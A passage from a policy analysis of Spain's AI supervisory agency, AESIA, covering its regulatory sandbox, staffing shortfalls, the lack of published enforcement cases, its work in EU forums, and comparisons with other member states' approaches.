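The organisers call the sandbox a success and a European first. The claim to be first is reasonable, and the European Commission's AI Office took part in the closing event, but there is less evidence of success. The ministry counted the systems that finished but did not report how far they had been from compliance at the start, which requirements caused the most trouble, or how many hours the work took. Those results would be the most useful to a small company deciding whether to build a high-risk product. The decree provided for a public report with conclusions,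 good practices and recommendations. At the closing event, AESIA still listed publishing good-practice guides among the next steps.

It is also hard to tell how much the sandbox improved the guides. The ministry had drafts before the companies started, and AESIA published the revised texts six months before the closing event. If verification was still under way when the revised texts came out, they don't include all of its lessons.

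The Omnibus has since weakened the case for starting so early. When López announced the selection, he presented the sandbox as a head start on rules due in August 2026, but most of the requirements that the participants practised will now apply more than a year later. The 11 providers will therefore benefit later than they expected, while other companies have more time to learn from the guides.

Industry's main complaint now is that a one-off trial is not enough. In *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita*, Hidalgo (2026), who heads AI at the digital industry association Adigital, called for a stable sandbox structure shared across Europe. Hidalgo argues that it would help complex technologies reach the market without relaxing the rules. An industry association has an obvious interest in more public support, but almost three quarters of the applications to the Spanish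 trial were unsuccessful, which backs up the argument.

### The permanent sandbox

Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other countries. This sandbox would offer companies considerably more than the Spanish trial did.

| | Spanish trial | Article 57 sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | The digital ministry | A national AI authority (AESIA, under the bill) |
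| Main purpose | Testing the requirements and writing guides | Developing and testing innovative systems before they go on sale |
| Fines under the AI Act | No exemption | None if the company keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith |
| Damage to others | The company is liable | The company is liable |
| Final report | No legal effect outside the sandbox | Supervisors and certifiers must take it into account favourably |

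The exemption can extend to other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible took an active part in supervising the system and gave guidance. The bill would require authorities that protect fundamental rights to take part in coordinating a sandbox when it affects their field.

The bill would have made AESIA responsible for the compulsory sandbox. Other AI authorities could have opened sandboxes in their own fields, such as one run by the Bank of Spain for credit scoring. In the text published by the Congreso de los Diputados, the government explains that it limited this right to AI authorities because participants need legal certainty and advice that matches the criteria supervisors will later apply. That would have fixed an odd feature of the trial, in which the ministry advised companies but other bodies would eventually supervise them. Each authority would also have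 had to show that it had enough resources and publish a yearly report on its sandbox.

Spain originally had until 2 August 2026 to do this, but in May the EU institutions provisionally agreed to extend the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update*. A&O Shearman notes that the final Omnibus kept the main compromises of that agreement, so the new deadline is very probably in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also lists stronger sandboxes among the main changes.

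There is no sign that the new sandbox has opened. In June 2026 AESIA was planning to invite applications under the bill, which lapsed in October. The government cannot simply reuse the 2023 decree, which was due to expire when the AI Act became applicable in Spain or after 36 months, whichever came first. The 36 months ended in November 2026, so the bill's clause repealing the decree would have had little practical effect.

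The next government could probably put AESIA in charge of the sandbox by decree, without waiting for a full AI law, because advising volunteers does not require the power to punish. Ireland similarly named its authorities by regulation. The government would have a little over seven months between the first sitting of the new parliament and the August deadline. But the exemption from fines, the new sandbox's biggest advantage over the first, will be worth little to companies in Spain until a law allows those fines.

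## What the agency has done so far

AESIA has spent most of its first two and a half years hiring staff, explaining the AI Act and working with other authorities in Europe. It also monitors the Spanish market for banned AI systems, but there is no public sign that it has fined anyone or ordered a company to change or withdraw a system.

### Fewer people than planned

AESIA's initial plan, which it revised in August 2024, provided for 23 employees in the first year and 41 after that, unless the agency received more powers. Four months later, the government told opposition deputies in a written answer, *Respuesta del Gobierno*, that AESIA expected to have up to 80 employees between 2024 and 2025.

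| Date | Staff | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 23, then 41 | AESIA's initial plan |
| December 2024 | Up to 80 by the end of 2025 | Government target |
| August 2025 | About 30 | Reported by AESIA |
| December 2025 | 55 in the next quarter | Forecast by AESIA |

At the time of its first-year review, AESIA had well under half of the 80 people the government had set as a target, with five months to go (AESIA, 2025). The 55 people that AESIA (2025) forecast in December would still have been less than 70% of that target. That forecast is well above the 41 people in the agency's own plan, but 80 is the fairer measure because the government set it after the EU had adopted the final AI Act, when it knew much more about the work ahead.

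It is doubtful that AESIA reached even 55 staff on time. On 25 March 2025 it opened a competition for permanent staff outside the collective agreement that covers most of the state's contracted employees. It was still calling candidates to interview on 29 May 2026, according to its *Valoración definitiva de méritos fase de concurso y convocatoria de entrevistas* (2026). Only on 1 July did Alberto Gago, the current director, sign AESIA's *Resolución de la Dirección de la Agencia Española de Supervisión* (2026), from the award stage. If the forecast of 55 counted on these recruits, the agency missed it by at least three months.

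AESIA hired managers first, although it describes the people it recruits as "multidisciplinary". By December 2024 it had a director, a secretary general, two heads of division, a deputy director and some administrative staff. The initial plan gave the unit for investigation and supervision three posts: a deputy director, a technical specialist and a secretary. These three were to design a supervision programme, investigate cases, check AI systems in the public and private sectors, handle serious incidents, coordinate the other authorities and report to the Commission. The director's office had six posts. A unit of three could not have done all this work, but AESIA has grown since then.

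At the end of 2024 AESIA still had no approved budget, so the digital ministry was paying its staff. On 25 August 2026 the cabinet changed the limits on what the agency may commit from future years' budgets, so that it could sign agreements and contract the services it needs (Ministerio de Hacienda, *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto*, 2026). AESIA can use such contracts to buy in skills it lacks. The government had made AESIA a state agency partly to give it flexibility in contracting, but the agency still needed the cabinet's permission to change these limits.

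### No published cases

The government told the same deputies that AESIA would be able to inspect prohibited practices from 2 February 2025, the day the bans took effect. That August, AESIA said it was already monitoring systems on sale or in use in Spain that might be banned. In MAPFRE Global Risks' interview *Ignasi Belda, director of AESIA* (2026), the agency's first director said it carried out random checks to gauge how well companies in general were complying, and followed up claims that arrived through its public mailbox, the European alert system or other public bodies. The magazine published the interview on 22 January 2026, but it probably describes earlier work, because Gago had taken over as director on 7 January, according to BOE (2026).

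There is no known official count of complaints, inspections, corrective orders or fines since February 2025, and no known decision against any company. AESIA may still have persuaded a company to drop a feature without opening a case, and it would have good reason to keep an unfinished investigation confidential. But a published fine under a new EU law would have attracted a lot of attention.

AESIA's public mailbox, the closest thing it has to a caseload, had received more than 500 enquiries by December 2025. AESIA says they concern the proper use of AI, so their number is a poor measure of suspected breaches. A teacher's question about whether a class may use a chatbot would count the same as an employee's report of a system that reads emotions at work.

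Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, received 30,931 complaints in 2025 and opened only 14 cases on its own initiative. AESIA should not be expected to receive as many complaints, because the AEPD has existed for decades and enforces a law that affects almost every organisation. But the figures show how heavily an established regulator relies on the public to find its cases. The AI governance bill would have given AESIA a single window for complaints, but the bill lapsed in October 2026. Until a new law creates one, AESIA has to find more of its cases itself, with a much smaller staff than the AEPD.

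In its best-known involvement in a case, AESIA agreed in March 2026 to send the European Commission and its AI Office technical evidence and documents about AI systems on social media that create sexualised images of people without their consent. The digital minister, Óscar López, linked this work to the Commission's investigation of Grok, the AI assistant on the platform X, which people had used to make fake nudes from videos of girls. Spain's national cybersecurity institute helped to collect the material, and the Instituto de las Mujeres, the state women's institute, was to add a report on the situation in Spain. The Commission, not AESIA, will decide what happens to X.

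On the same day, AESIA and the women's institute signed a cooperation agreement, described in the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *La AESIA se alía con el Instituto de las Mujeres* (2026). AESIA promised to alert the institute to high-risk systems, share documents, organise technical tests and train its own staff in equality. For example, if a hiring tool ranked women lower than equally qualified men, the two bodies could test it together. The agreement gives AESIA more expertise in finding bias but no new power to punish it.

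The initial plan went further. AESIA's reports on AI used by public bodies were to be binding and could determine whether a system stayed in use. The plan also included an AI safety institute to study technical and social risks, and a national centre to certify high-risk systems. AESIA's August 2025 review mentions neither the institute nor the centre. It gives more space to outreach, reporting that staff had taken part in more than 100 events and achieved over 12,000 "impacts", a term the agency does not define. At the end of 2025, the agency ran a Christmas campaign on AI in toys.

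Most of the rules are not yet in force, so it is sensible for AESIA to start with advice. But the bans on prohibited practices already apply, and AESIA has not published any action on them. The missing law on penalties explains this better than the timing of the rules does, and the small staff probably contributed.

### What the directors said

In 2025, as calls for a delay grew in other European countries, Belda told the news service MLex that AESIA would be ready to enforce the AI Act on schedule. MLex went further in its headline, *Spain will be ready to enforce EU AI Act without delays*. Both claims now look too optimistic, since Spain reached August 2025 without a law on penalties and with about 30 people at the agency. Belda could not pass that law, and the EU later postponed the high-risk requirements. Still, as the agency's director, Belda was well placed to know how much depended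 on a bill that the government had not yet sent to Congress.

In September 2026, AESIA's director, Gago, rejected the idea that AI was running out of control, but called for more transparency and responsibility and more contact between companies and the public sector, according to La Región's *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté hoy “desbocada”* (2026). Asked about warnings from AI developers, Gago answered that a human always decides whether to deploy a system, and that AESIA wants human supervision before deployment. Gago also said that companies whose AI harms people's health or fundamental rights must face the consequences.

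The call for transparency fits the agency's situation, since a supervisor with few inspectors depends on what companies disclose. The reassurance is weaker, because a person's decision to switch a system on is little evidence that anyone can notice and correct its mistakes afterwards. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use. Gago also based the claim partly on Europe's legal framework and the institutions that oversee it. In Spain part of that framework was missing, so companies could not yet face the consequences Gago had in mind, at least under the AI Act.

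### Work in Europe

AESIA has done more in European forums than in enforcement. According to its 2025 review, Spain, with the agency's help, took part in about twenty working groups that the Commission's AI Office set up, and sent as many people as the rules allowed. The groups covered subjects including AI in healthcare and good practice for general-purpose models. National authorities do not supervise those models, so working groups are one of the few ways AESIA can influence how the EU treats them.

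The European AI Board, a separate body with one representative from each member state, coordinates national authorities, advises the Commission and issues opinions on how to apply the Act. The Commission's original proposal would have given each country's seat to its national supervisory authority, and AESIA's initial plan cites this as one reason for creating the agency. The final Act lets each government choose its representative. AESIA's review focuses on the working groups and does not mention the Board, so it is unclear how involved the agency is there.

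In September 2026, civil servants from Poland and Lithuania visited A Coruña to learn how Spain was applying the AI Act. AESIA advised them on technical and regulatory questions and presented its approach to supervision, governance and support for companies, as esRadio's *La Aesia recibe en La Coruña a delegaciones de Polonia y Lituania* (2026) reports. The visits were part of the project "Improving the implementation of the AI Act in Poland, Lithuania and Spain", which the Commission chose from more than 300 applications by member states.

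The EU supports the project through its Technical Support Instrument, which provides expertise to governments carrying out reforms. The European Commission classes it as a "study visit project" and lists it among the seven projects it approved for Spain in 2026. Because Spain is a beneficiary as well as an adviser, the visits are better seen as an exchange than as a consultancy. They are still some evidence that other governments think they can learn from AESIA.

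The guests had chosen a different model from Spain's. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, Poland and Lithuania were the only EU countries relying on a single supervisor in March 2026, while most others were spreading the work over existing regulators. France planned to involve 14 bodies. Spain is in between, with a specialised agency and a bill that would have shared the work among many bodies.

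### Was Spain really first?

Spain was arguably the first country to create an agency to supervise AI, since AESIA's statute is older than the AI Act. A policy brief by the think tank interface, mostly about Poland's plans, also cites AESIA as an early example of a dedicated AI supervisor.

AESIA has a much weaker claim to being the first authority with working powers. La Moncloa (2024) presented it in June of that year as Spain's market surveillance authority and single point of contact, but more than a year later AESIA wrote that it "will be designated" as both. The bill was supposed to make these designations, so the agency's legal position has hardly changed since.

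Three other countries took different routes, which the documentation staff of the Congreso de los Diputados compared in August 2026:

- **Ireland** began in July 2025 with bodies it already had. Only in June 2026 did a bill propose an AI Office of Ireland as an independent statutory body.
- **Germany** acted later but more completely. Its law of July 2026 also promotes sandboxes, and legislators finished it so late that they could include the changes that the Digital Omnibus made to the AI Act.
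- **Italy** passed a general AI law on 23 September 2025 but left much of the detail to the government. Ministers approved a draft decree on the authorities' powers in June 2026 and sent it to parliament on 3 July.

Ireland named its authorities before Spain did, and Germany has both supervisors and penalties, while Spain has neither in law. Italy is closer to Spain, because it also started early and left the practical powers for later.

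As for being the first to enforce the AI Act, Spain would need a case to point to, and AESIA has not published one.

### A new agency or an existing regulator?

The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives three reasons for having AESIA: companies, especially small ones, know where to go with questions; Spain has a voice in Brussels when the EU develops standards; and citizens can trust that AI in public services respects their rights. The agency's guides and its place in the working groups support the first two. The third depends on whether AESIA can stop a harmful system, and it has not yet shown publicly that it can.

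Starting early also has a practical advantage. If one round of permanent hiring takes 15 months, a country that waits to hire until its supervisor has full powers will at first have nobody to use them. A specialised agency can lend its experts to bodies that need them only a few times a year.

The main argument for giving the job to an existing regulator is that it already has inspectors, lawyers and a steady supply of complaints, and knows how to build a case that survives in court. AESIA had to find an office, hire staff and make itself known to the public at the same time, under a statute based on a proposal that the EU then changed. Even with a separate agency, the bill still needed a joint commission to coordinate the various supervisors.

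The AEPD's warnings about AI in the autumn of 2026 are a slightly unfair basis for favouring the existing regulator over AESIA, because the AEPD was applying data protection law, which has penalties. If the government had given the AI Act to the AEPD in 2023, the AEPD would also have had to wait for a Spanish law before it could fine anyone under the Act. Ireland's existing regulators were still waiting for the equivalent Irish law in August 2026.

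The new agency does worse on staffing, which is a fairer test. A large regulator could have moved a dozen experienced inspectors to AI within weeks and hired specialists to work with them. AESIA had to recruit almost everyone, often from posts in other cities. Its initial plan called for incentives to persuade civil servants to move to A Coruña.
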